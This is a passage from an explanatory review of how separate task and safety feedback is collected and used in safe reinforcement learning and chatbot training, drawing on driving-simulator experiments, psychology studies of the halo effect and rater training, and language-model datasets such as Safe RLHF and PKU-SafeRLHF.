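Applying the comparison of two instructions described earlier to their existing data could answer the question without new labelling. If raters chose the unsafe clip in mixed pairs about equally often under both questions, either the instruction had almost no effect or the unsafe clips showed worse task performance. Each car's speed and progress would help distinguish these explanations.

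### Simulated raters with no safety weight

Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks. A computer compared 10,000 pairs of clips by their true task reward and labelled each clip by its true cost, so the results show how PreSa performs when the labels contain no errors.

PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, including all nine driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator. On a scale where a cost of 1 is the limit and a reward of 1 is the best in the data, PreSa averaged a reward of 0.32 and a cost of 0.51 in MetaDrive. The adapted Safe RLHF averaged a slightly higher reward, 0.37, but it also averaged a cost of 1.25 and exceeded the limit on seven of the nine driving tasks.

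One of the baselines merged the two kinds of feedback, giving a clip a positive label only if it was both safe and preferred, and a negative label otherwise. In MetaDrive, the resulting policy had a cost of 0.09 but a reward of about zero. This way of merging judgements is crude, and a person's overall comparison would preserve more information. But the merged labels came from the same error-free answers that PreSa used, so the poor reward came entirely from combining them.

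PreSa also left about half of the cost limit unused in MetaDrive. This is more likely because the researchers scaled the limit down for short clips than because the task reward contained too much caution, the possible explanation for unused budget given earlier. Suppose Medium incurs its whole cost of 2 in the first half of the junction. The whole drive meets a budget of 2, but a clip of the first half exceeds its share of 1 and gets an unsafe label. With human raters, it would be hard to tell whether unused budget came from strict labels or from safety weight left in the task reward.

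### Why random errors are a poor stand-in for safety concern

The researchers reversed some of the answers at random to imitate unreliable raters. The table shows their results averaged over four tasks, in which a ball or a drone has to run or circle.

| Errors | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 30% of comparisons reversed | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 30% of safety labels reversed | 0.34 | 0.91 |

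Errors in the task comparisons mostly reduced task reward, while errors in the safety labels mostly made the agent less safe and took it over the limit in two of the four tasks. This favours separate feedback, because errors in the task comparisons did little harm to safety.

The test doesn't show that PreSa can tolerate raters who fail to ignore safety. If a rater would choose a clip with probability p, reversing answers at random with probability q changes this to

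q + (1 − 2q)p

If the random reversal rate q is below one-half, the more popular clip stays more popular, so a large dataset still reveals the right order. A safety weight always shifts answers toward the lower-cost clip, in proportion to the difference in cost. With β = 1 and 30% random reversals, raters choose Fast over Slow 68% of the time instead of 95%. With a safety weight of 1 and no random reversals, they choose Fast 27% of the time, and collecting more comparisons only makes the learner more certain that Slow is better at the task.

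Gong and colleagues had the reward and cost of every clip, so they could have simulated this directly by generating comparisons from r − εc for several values of ε and checking at which value PreSa's performance starts to drop.

Another of their experiments is more informative about conflict pairs. They removed every pair in which the preferred clip was unsafe, including pairs in which both clips were unsafe, and trained again on eight tasks. The average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, since PreSa still earned 0.42 with only 100 randomly chosen pairs. The removed pairs must have helped teach the agent what good performance looks like, even though their preferred clips were unsafe.

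Training on the smaller dataset raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.77, although one might expect it to produce a safe but slow agent. On some tasks the agent did almost nothing, while on others its cost was several times the limit and it still earned no reward. One possible reason is that the filter removes many unsafe clips, which the safety constraint needs as examples of what to avoid. PreSa is also sensitive to its settings, and a different balance of safe and unsafe clips may require different settings.

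Safety-minded raters would reverse many of these pairs in which an unsafe clip deserved to win on the task, which is probably worse for the learned policy than leaving them out. The experiment therefore suggests that the policy could be much worse if raters fail to ignore safety, although it doesn't show how much weight they would still have to give safety for that to happen.

### Attaching reasons to choices

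Kazantzidis and colleagues also ask about safety explicitly, but they combine the answers into a single reward for both task and safety. Their method, DROPJ, first uses recordings of a car-racing game to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the game will look like after each action. A person then plays inside this learned simulator for about five minutes, occasionally driving onto the grass on purpose, which does no harm there. The rater compares clips from these sessions.

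For each pair of clips, the rater says whether each one is safe, and says which is better only if both are safe. The answers determine a label between 0 and 1, and the reward model is trained to match this label with its predicted probability that the first clip wins. Because that probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula, each label corresponds to a particular difference between the two clips' scores.

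| Rater's answers | Label | Lead of the first clip that matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | Unlimited |
| Both safe, first is better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both safe, no preference | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both safe, second is better | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 | Unlimited in the other direction |

The figure of 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25. A task-based preference can therefore justify only a modest lead, however much better one clip is, while a safety-based preference can justify a lead of any size. The questionnaire builds in the veto described earlier, because in a conflict pair with one unsafe clip, the safe clip wins automatically and the rater never answers the task question.

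Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that when the model scores two clips equally, a label of 1 pushes the scores apart twice as strongly as a label of 0.75. The model is therefore likely to favour safety, but the proof doesn't guarantee that every safe clip will score higher than every unsafe one.

### What the reasons changed in the racing game

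The researchers tested DROPJ against plain comparisons and comparisons that allowed ties, using 500 answers for each method. Giving reasons took little extra time, averaging 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.1 for plain comparisons and 7.4 for comparisons that allowed ties.

They then tested each trained car in ten races. The car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than those trained on plain comparisons (p = 0.0036) or comparisons with ties (p = 0.0215). It slowed down for corners, where the others sometimes ran wide or spun. But it scored significantly lower than the car trained on comparisons with ties (p = 0.0058). The researchers suggest that plain comparisons are better suited to an actual race and DROPJ to a city centre.

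Even in the plain version, the rater was supposed to prefer a car on the road to one on the grass. Both versions therefore included safety and differed mainly in how strongly it counted, so the study didn't test task-only comparisons. When the researchers gave safety reasons and other reasons the same weight, DROPJ became equivalent to comparisons with ties. For any given weight on the other reasons, a higher weight on safety reduced driving on the grass. A designer can therefore adjust the balance between task and safety after collecting the answers, provided the raters have said which choices were about safety.

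The p-values also need careful interpretation because they describe differences between trained cars over ten races each, and one person supplied all the answers used to train those cars. A second person repeated all of the DROPJ labelling. The car trained on those answers stayed off the grass completely and scored about 2,086, which was not significantly different from the score of the first person's DROPJ car. A car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's true reward scored about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

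The two labellers agreed much more about safety than about the task. Among pairs that neither skipped, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. This supports the earlier idea that people with different goals can share a safety standard, although driving on grass is an easy case to judge.

DROPJ tolerated wrong answers about pairs of safe clips better than wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, DROPJ lost some of its score but stayed almost entirely off the grass, while the plain methods deteriorated badly. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ coped to some extent at 10% and broke down above 15%.

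### When reasons overlap

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The rater now named the most serious problem in either clip and then chose the better clip, and each kind of problem had its own weight. Small changes in the weights visibly changed how the car drove. In the version with potholes but no other cars, when the pothole weight was lowered from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the grass weight was lowered instead, the car avoided potholes even if it had to drive on the grass.

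The weights didn't always work independently. With other cars on the track, slightly lowering the weight on collisions also increased contact with potholes, because collisions pushed the car into them.

The stated reasons weren't fully separate either. The researchers found that answers giving the "default" reason, which was supposed to cover everything except the named dangers, also made the car safer. The questionnaire counted only actual contact as a safety problem, and raters had used the default reason to reject clips in which the car was heading towards an obstacle but hadn't yet hit it. A designer who treated the default answers as pure task comparisons would have put some of the raters' caution about collisions into the task reward.

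Despite this problem, the order of DROPJ's questions suggests a way to reduce the need for a task-only instruction. If researchers ask about the task only when both clips are safe, raters have no danger to ignore. But this would leave out many pairs. Of the 428 pairs that at least one of the two labellers answered, 325 contained an unsafe clip, so about three-quarters provided no information about task performance.

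The approach also works best when "safe" means no cost at all. With a budget of 2, a rater might label both Medium and Slow safe, but they differ in cost, so a safety weight could still influence the choice between them. A learner trained without task comparisons involving Fast also can't estimate how much reward a larger budget would bring.

### Asking only about safety

Researchers don't need task comparisons if they already have a task reward. Driving suits this approach. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that a car's travel time is easy to measure, but it is hard to write a formula that covers every aggressive lane change or risky overtaking manoeuvre.

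Li and colleagues take this approach, using the safety comparisons and labels described earlier. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a series of goals under a cost limit of 20, their agent earned a reward of 23.4 at a cost of 18.5. An agent trained with the true cost function earned 23.5 at a cost of 20.7. Using the standard Bradley–Terry model, which tends to underestimate average cost, led to a cost of 27.0. In two simulated highway tasks with a limit of 0.1, their method led to costs of 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard model again led to costs above the limit.

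Chirra and colleagues use safety labels without comparisons. An evaluator must label a clip unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, a rule the researchers chose because they expected personal judgement to be less consistent. This rule tends to make their method overestimate cost, because harmless moments that often appear in unsafe clips are treated as unsafe too. When Li and colleagues ran the method on the goal task, it had a cost of only 8.2 but a reward of just 5.8. Chirra and colleagues got much better results on a similar task by labelling single moments instead of longer clips. This would be a lot of work for human raters, but the researchers used a script to provide the labels.

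Raters asked only about safety must still ignore how well the agent did the task. Li and colleagues assume feedback without noise or inconsistencies, so their results don't show how well people can do this. Suppose a rater who should judge only the safety cost C forgives κ units of it for each unit of task reward R. The learned cost is then C − κR, and the constraint is looser for agents that do the task well.

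This error is more dangerous than a residual safety weight in task comparisons. A residual safety weight in the task reward can make a policy too cautious, but a correct cost constraint still limits the danger. If admiration for fast driving gets into the cost function, the constraint is wrong. With κ = 0.5, for example, Medium has a learned cost of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, while a new clip with a task reward of 14 and a true cost of 4 has a learned cost of 4 − 7 = −3. The learned cost function therefore ranks the new clip as safer than Medium, even though its true cost is twice as high.

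## Experiments on rating one quality while ignoring another

Psychologists have studied for about a century how well people can judge one quality without letting another affect the answer. Their experiments used lecturers, essays and employees instead of driving clips, but they bear on whether raters can judge only the task when told to, which Gong and colleagues assumed but did not test.

### The halo effect

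The halo effect, named by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920, is the tendency of a rater's view of one quality to affect ratings of another. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, people guess at what they don't know, for instance by assuming that a likeable politician has sensible policies. In the strong version, they misjudge something they can see or hear clearly. The weak version could affect a rater who has to guess whether a car would have arrived after the clip ended, and the strong version could affect even a rater who sees the whole journey.

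To test the strong version, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warmly and say he enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him act coldly and say he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

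Students rated the warm instructor 5.48 for likeability on an eight-point scale, and the cold one 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the warm version were evenly split on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version disliked it.

The instructor might simply have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent videos couldn't rule out a change in his accent, so the evidence on the accent is weaker.

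The students didn't notice the influence. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said no. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version tended to say that these had made them like him less. Most students stuck to their denials under further questioning, some of them heatedly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review from the same year, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

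A rater who sees the faster car hit something could therefore pick the slower one and sincerely say they considered only progress. If the halo effect lowers a clip's apparent task performance by h for each unit of safety cost, it changes the rater's choices exactly as a residual safety weight of h would. The choices alone therefore can't show whether the rater ignored the instruction or tried to follow it and misjudged the task, but a firmer instruction would help only in the first case.

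Nisbett and Wilson's study differs from clip comparisons in two ways. They never told the students to disregard how likeable the instructor was, so the study doesn't show whether his likeability would still have influenced ratings after such an instruction. They also asked how students would feel about each characteristic if they took his course. An accent may really be more irritating in someone you dislike, whereas feelings have less room to affect an answer about how far a car got. Still, the effect isn't limited to matters of taste. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) describes an older study in which students judged a guest lecturer to be taller when he was introduced as a high-status academic.

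Later work supports the basic finding. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had been told that a lecturer was warm considered him a more effective teacher than did students who had been told he was cold. A follow-up, *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (Wetzel, Wilson and Kort, 1981), found that warning raters about the effect did not protect them from it. The size of the effect also depends on the rater's mood. Forgas had 246 people recall a happy or sad event and then judge an essay with a picture of its supposed author. A good mood increased the influence of the picture, and a bad mood eliminated it. Watching a crash might likewise make raters more careful, but a crash is much harder to overlook than an author's photograph, and nobody seems to have tested this with clips.

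### When correlated ratings are correct

Many older studies inferred a halo effect from correlations between people's ratings of different qualities. Nisbett and Wilson reject this inference because the qualities themselves may be correlated. People with pleasant personalities might, on average, be better looking. Raters' tastes can also produce a correlation without one judgement influencing the other. In their example, a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both students' ratings of personality and looks will correlate.

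The objection matters for driving because a crash usually reduces the car's progress too. Agreement between task-only answers and safety labels therefore isn't evidence that raters still gave weight to safety when asked to judge only the task.

*Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* tested how far real correlations between qualities explain correlations in their ratings. Participants watched and rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the rated qualities were correlated. The real correlations had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and the effect was reliable only when the sets differed extremely. Raters overestimated the correlation only when it was actually low. They may have had a fixed idea of how closely good qualities go together, which would be especially misleading in a set of conflict pairs, where doing the task well always goes with more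 danger.

A low correlation between task and safety ratings doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and the usual measures of rating error, including halo. A designer therefore can't conclude that an instruction worked just because the task and safety answers have become less alike, since careless answers to the task question could have the same effect. To test the instruction, the designer needs clips whose task reward is already known.

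### Rating criteria together or separately

If one judgement biases another, asking for them at different times might help. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) tested this with paid workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, they rated a text on all five criteria at once. In the other, each task covered one criterion, and tasks for different criteria appeared on different days. In total, 549 workers rated the reviews and 589 rated the profiles.

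The table shows the average variance of the ratings, first across the criteria for one worker and one text, and then across the texts for one worker and one criterion.

| Variance | Reviews: separate | Reviews: together | Profiles: separate | Profiles: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across criteria | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Across texts | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.91 |

Workers who rated all the criteria at once gave them more similar scores, as the halo effect predicts. The average rating hardly changed, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed the difference.

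Part of the drop occurred because workers gave fewer 1s and 5s when they rated everything together, and keeping to the middle of the scale makes all ratings more alike. But this can't explain the whole drop, because it would also have brought each worker's average scores for different texts closer together, and these averages spread out slightly. That is what one would expect if a good or bad impression moved the ratings on all the criteria in the same direction.

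The timing is a harder problem, because a worker who felt stricter on Tuesday than on Monday would give more varied scores across criteria even without a halo effect in either condition. Many workers also took part in both conditions (137 for the reviews and 262 for the profiles), and Ito and Kashima are inconsistent about which condition came first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rating criteria together changes the answers, but weaker evidence of how much of that change is due to the halo effect.

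Separate questions also cost twice as much per text. Workers earned 5 cents for rating a text on all five criteria at once, and 2 cents for each criterion rated separately.

Ito and Kashima also tried to correct the joint ratings statistically. Their basic model predicts a rating from the quality of the text, an adjustment for the criterion, and the worker's general leniency. The corrected model adds an impression, a random number for each worker and text that raises or lowers that worker's scores for that text on all criteria together. It also assumes that a worker's ratings of a text are equally noisy on every criterion.

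They tested the models on joint ratings from five to ten workers, using the average of 100 separate ratings as the correct answer. With ten workers, the correction raised the correlation with the correct overall ranking from 0.31 to 0.60 for reviews and from 0.74 to 0.82 for profiles. Its estimates of single criteria were less reliable. With ten workers, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.52 for the coherence of reviews but fell from 0.58 to 0.38 for workers' "overall" ratings of profiles. This is a drawback for task-only judgements, where the designer wants one criterion rather than general quality.

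The correction would have a more basic problem with crashes, because its model assumes that workers' impressions of a text vary around its true quality, so that averaging over enough workers removes the error. If a crash lowers every rater's opinion of how well the car did the task, averaging won't remove that error, and the model will treat the effect of the crash as low task quality. Separate questions, like the separate runs in the driving study, have a similar weakness because the rater still sees the crash.

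### How managers weigh harm

Employers face a similar problem, because an overall performance rating can combine good work with harmful conduct. In *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings*, Rotundo and Sackett (2002) used a method called policy capturing to measure how managers combine the two. The researcher writes descriptions of imaginary cases, asks for an overall rating of each, and uses regression to estimate the weight each rater gives to each quality. This is essentially the method described earlier for estimating λ, with ratings instead of comparisons.

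Managers from 15 organisations, 504 in all, each rated 34 imaginary employees on a five-point scale. The managers supervised accountants, nurses, administrative assistants, cashiers or machine operators. Each employee's description had one sentence about their work, one about helpful behaviour beyond the job, and one about harmful behaviour, such as spreading false rumours about colleagues. Rotundo and Sackett combined the sentences at random, so good workers were no less likely to do harm than bad ones. They also chose sentences that covered a similar range from good to bad on each quality.

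On average, managers gave harmful behaviour about as much weight as work. The standardised weights were 0.50 for work, −0.52 for harm and 0.29 for helpfulness. But managers differed, and a cluster analysis divided them into three groups. The last column of the table is the weight on harm divided by the weight on work, ignoring the sign. This ratio corresponds to λ, except that the units are standard deviations.

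| Group | Managers | Weight on work | Weight on harm | Harm relative to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | 417 | 0.50 | −0.53 | 1.1 |
| Work first | 54 | 0.67 | −0.36 | 0.5 |
| Harm first | 33 | 0.30 | −0.68 | 2.3 |

The manager's organisation, age, sex, education and experience did not consistently explain the differences. So a designer who pools overall comparisons probably can't use raters' backgrounds to predict the mix of weights they give to safety.

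Harmful behaviour also lowered the managers' ratings of good workers more than those of poor ones. Rotundo and Sackett consider this difference too small to matter in practice, but their coefficients imply a weight on harm of about 0.63 for employees whose work was one standard deviation above average, compared with 0.32 for those one standard deviation below. The scale may partly explain the difference, because the average rating was only 2.3 out of 5 and poor workers' ratings had little room to fall. If the pattern also holds for clips, a safety weight estimated from ordinary pairs would be too low for conflict pairs, in which the dangerous clip is the one that does the task well.

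The weights also depend on how common serious harm is. When Rotundo and Sackett reanalysed the ratings as though serious harm were rare, the weight on harm fell and the weight on work rose. This may help explain why Choi, Miao and colleagues found in *Relative Importance of Major Job Performance Dimensions* that work had the largest weight in supervisors' overall ratings and harmful behaviour the smallest. Standardised weights from two sets of clips aren't comparable if one contains many more crashes than the other. The raw ratio used to define λ avoids this particular problem.

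These studies measure what people do when asked for an overall verdict. They give a reason to expect a large λ, but they can't show how much of it would remain under a task-only instruction, because nobody asked the managers to rate the work alone. Rotundo and Sackett suggest separate ratings as a better way to validate recruitment tests, assuming raters are free of halo.

### Warning raters or teaching them a standard

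Employers have tried to improve ratings by training raters. Two of the main approaches are error training and frame-of-reference training. Error training teaches raters to recognize and avoid common mistakes, such as halo and leniency. Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard by defining each quality, showing examples of good and bad performance, and giving feedback on practice ratings.

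Woehr and Huffcutt compared these approaches in a 1994 meta-analysis of 29 studies. They found that error training reduced halo or leniency, while frame-of-reference training seemed best for accuracy (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020, *Rater Training in Medical Education*). The effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy was 0.83 standard deviations (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019, *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*), which would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012, *Rater training revisited*) repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and estimated the effect at 0.50, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones.

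Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on video. Error training reduced halo without improving accuracy, while accuracy training improved it. People who received both were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo but didn't improve accuracy.

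This is likely because raters who learn to see similar scores as a mistake will spread their scores out, even when the qualities really are similar. Telling raters to ignore safety could also make them overcorrect. Some might choose the more dangerous clip to prove that the danger hadn't influenced them, or stop counting the progress a car lost by crashing.

Such overcorrection amounts to a negative residual safety weight, so danger counts as good task performance. Without a safety constraint, this could be much worse than excess caution. With a constraint and a correct cost function, training can usually cancel the negative weight by raising the fine, which has no upper limit. At ε = −0.3, for example, a fine of ν* + 0.3 restores the right total weight on cost. The exception is when the budget is so large that the best policy doesn't use all of it. The agent may then give up task reward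 to take pointless risks until it reaches the budget.

The evidence on combining methods is mixed. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several kinds of training on 85 students and 42 employees. Participants whose course combined error training, a shared standard and practice in observation gave the task ratings closest to experts' ratings. This conflicts with Pulakos's result, but the student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, and the course included more than the two methods Pulakos combined.

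Results from medicine are less encouraging. Vergis and colleagues reviewed 14 studies in which doctors learned to assess trainees. None of the four studies of technical skills found a significant benefit, and only four of the other ten did. In one, 47 surgeons rated videos of trainees stitching and tying knots, a task fairly similar to rating clips of a robot. A training video based on the frame-of-reference approach didn't significantly improve their agreement. However, many of the studies were small, and the one Vergis and colleagues rated as high quality found an improvement in agreement that lasted eight months.

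A typical training course is short enough for a labelling project. In the studies that Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Beyond rating accuracy*, students spent about 45 minutes reading definitions, discussing examples, rating a practice video and hearing why it deserved a particular score. Across 471 participants, training helped most with recognising poor performance. It might help a task-only rater recognise that a cautious car did the task badly.

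Workplace researchers also have to decide which rating is correct. In these studies, three graduate students watched each video and agreed on its scores. Gorman and colleagues note that experts often disagree and that researchers define such "true scores" in different ways. A driving simulator can record progress exactly, which would provide a more reliable standard for training like that given to raters in the delivery game. But if the designer uses MetaDrive's default reward as the standard, the feedback will teach raters to penalise collisions.

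### Facts and verdicts

To avoid these problems, a designer might ask for facts, such as which car got further, instead of asking which performed better. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) show that this kind of change affects the answers. They asked some people whether an image or text had certain features, and others whether it broke a rule that depended on those features. For instance, some people said whether a dog looked aggressive, while others said whether it violated a housing policy that banned aggressive dogs. The factual answers implied more violations than people reported when asked directly whether the rule was broken.

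Models trained on the factual labels also made significantly different judgements from those trained on the direct labels, and the choice of label could affect performance more than dataset size did. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, says in MIT IMES's *Study* that people would label features differently if they knew someone would use those features for a judgement.

For safety labels, this means that asking "did the car touch another vehicle?" can't simply replace asking "was this driving unsafe?". A rater might report a light touch at parking speed but not judge the driving unsafe. A cost function built from answers to the factual question could then be stricter than the raters would want.

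Factual questions look more attractive for task comparisons, because the designer wants to keep verdicts out. For example, the answer to "Which car was closer to its destination at the end of the clip?" doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the crash. But such questions work only when the designer can say what counts as good performance, which is rarely possible for tasks like cleaning a table.

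Ghassemi's explanation also suggests that the stated purpose of the labels matters. If raters believe their answers will teach a car to drive, they may hesitate to choose a clip in which the car hits someone, even when told to judge only task performance. Telling them that a separate safety label will count against that clip might help. Nobody appears to have tested this. Balagopalan and colleagues asked labellers different questions about the same quality, without requiring them to ignore a second one.

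### Risky choices that end well

In an error related to the halo effect, people judge a decision by a result that nobody could have known in advance. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students and asked how good the thinking behind them was. In one case, a doctor chose an operation that would relieve a patient's pain and probably prolong his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Some students read that the patient recovered and others that he died. Students rated the same decisions more highly when they turned out well, even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

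Raters of clips are likely to do the same. Suppose a car overtakes on a blind bend and meets no oncoming traffic. Raters making an overall comparison will probably prefer it to a car that did the same and met a lorry, although both drivers took the same risk. In a task-only comparison, whether that preference is an error depends on whether raters are told to judge the events in the clip or, as in the regret model, the quality of the decisions.

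Safety labels are more exposed to this bias, since a rater may call the lucky overtake safe. A large, representative collection of clips would mostly correct the error. If the manoeuvre ends in a collision one time in ten, and raters label only the collisions unsafe, about 100 of every 1,000 such clips will be labelled unsafe. A model that predicts labels from the car's situation and action can learn the 10% risk from these. With only 20 such clips, there is a 12% chance that none contains a collision, in which case the model would learn that overtaking on a blind bend is safe.

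Baron and Hershey told their students the odds, so the students learned nothing more about the decision from its outcome. A rater watching a short clip usually doesn't know the odds. If a car passes close to a cyclist without touching them, the rater can't tell whether the agent judged the gap precisely or was lucky, so the good outcome is some evidence of skill. Asking raters to disregard outcomes completely would discard that evidence. Showing them several attempts at the same manoeuvre would give them a better idea of the risk.

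## Language-model labelling with separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness

Chatbot developers have collected far more separate judgements of task and safety than researchers working on robots or cars. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) alone gathered 166,800 comparisons for *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Raters in these projects read two answers to the same prompt instead of watching two clips. Helpfulness corresponds to task reward and harmfulness to safety cost.

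A rater who sees a language model's whole answer doesn't have to guess what happens next, as they do when a driving clip ends. But task and safety conflict more directly than they do in driving. A car can usually cross a junction without hitting anything, but when someone asks how to build a bomb, a more accurate and complete answer is also more dangerous. Pairing a full answer to that request with a refusal therefore produces a conflict pair almost by definition.

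### Early instructions

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described an early large collection of human comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid raters chatted with a language model and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the Anthropic team's policy of letting raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

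Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. The jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, described earlier, used the same dataset and showed a similar split. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so a score below chance means the two sets of choices reflect opposing preferences. But the raters judged different conversations under each instruction, and an ordinary request for help seldom involves any danger. The result therefore doesn't show that a rater who sees a dangerous answer can ignore the danger.

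OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT from the same year, relied on overall rankings. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers therefore asked for a lower safety weight in the rankings that trained the reward model than in the evaluation. If labellers had ranked the same answers under both priorities, the researchers could have measured how far the instruction shifted the weight.

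### Separate labels in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues had raters judge the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The rater then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness, which covered clarity, relevance and quality, and once for harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a rater should choose a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless.

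In early consultations, Dai and colleagues learned that raters might struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another on the difference between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings. They tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model in the usual way. The cost model used both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Each pair of answers added this amount to its training loss:

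−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁C(worse)) − log σ(s₂C(better))

Here C is the learned cost, "worse" is the more harmful answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The signs s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains C to give the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes zero a fixed reference point that comparisons alone don't provide.

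Training then maximised the reward while an adjustable penalty kept the average cost below a threshold. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful.

The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate penalties of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable penalty. This fits Ray and colleagues' point that nobody can know the right penalty in advance, although testing seven values is a coarse search.

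To test the effect of separating the questions, Dai and colleagues collected single overall preferences for the first-round answers and used them to train a model with ordinary RLHF. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. As in the driving study, this model was trained without safety labels or a constraint, so the separate helpfulness question may have contributed little to the difference.

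### What rater agreement measures

Raters agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on 61.65% of overall comparisons. In quality checks, which measured agreement with the researchers, the approval rate was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the overall ones. Dai and colleagues count both differences as advantages of asking separate questions.

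Two raters who each choose the first answer with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs were equally hard, agreement of 69.00% would mean that each rater chose the more popular answer about 81% of the time, and 61.65% would mean about 74%. The separate questions therefore produced somewhat more consistent answers, which is useful for training.

Raters may still have taken the other quality into account. We can return to Fast and Slow, with β = 1 and three groups of raters who have all been told to judge the task alone.

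| Raters | Choose Fast | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| All ignore safety | 95% | 91% |
| All keep a safety weight of 2 | 1% | 99% |
| Half of each | 48% | 50% |

Agreement is highest in the group in which everyone disobeys. Agreement shows whether raters share a standard, but not which one. When the question is about overall quality, each rater decides how much weight to give safety, and differences in those weights could alone explain the lower agreement. An instruction would also raise agreement if raters still gave safety some weight, as long as they all gave it the same weight. The halo effect might raise agreement too, if a shocking answer lowers every rater's opinion of its helpfulness.

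The higher approval figure is partly a result of the acceptance rule, because Dai and colleagues accepted a batch of separate labels only if the sampled answers matched their own at least 90% of the time. They had also selected raters for agreement with their answer keys. If the researchers let safety influence their judgements of helpfulness, this process would have favoured raters who did the same.

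### Overall and separate labels on the same pairs

Ji and colleagues collected separate and overall labels for the same pairs of answers, which a direct test of the instruction requires. They released the labels publicly, but they did not report in their paper how often the helpfulness choice matched the harmlessness choice or the overall one. Instead, they compared the models trained on each kind of label. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

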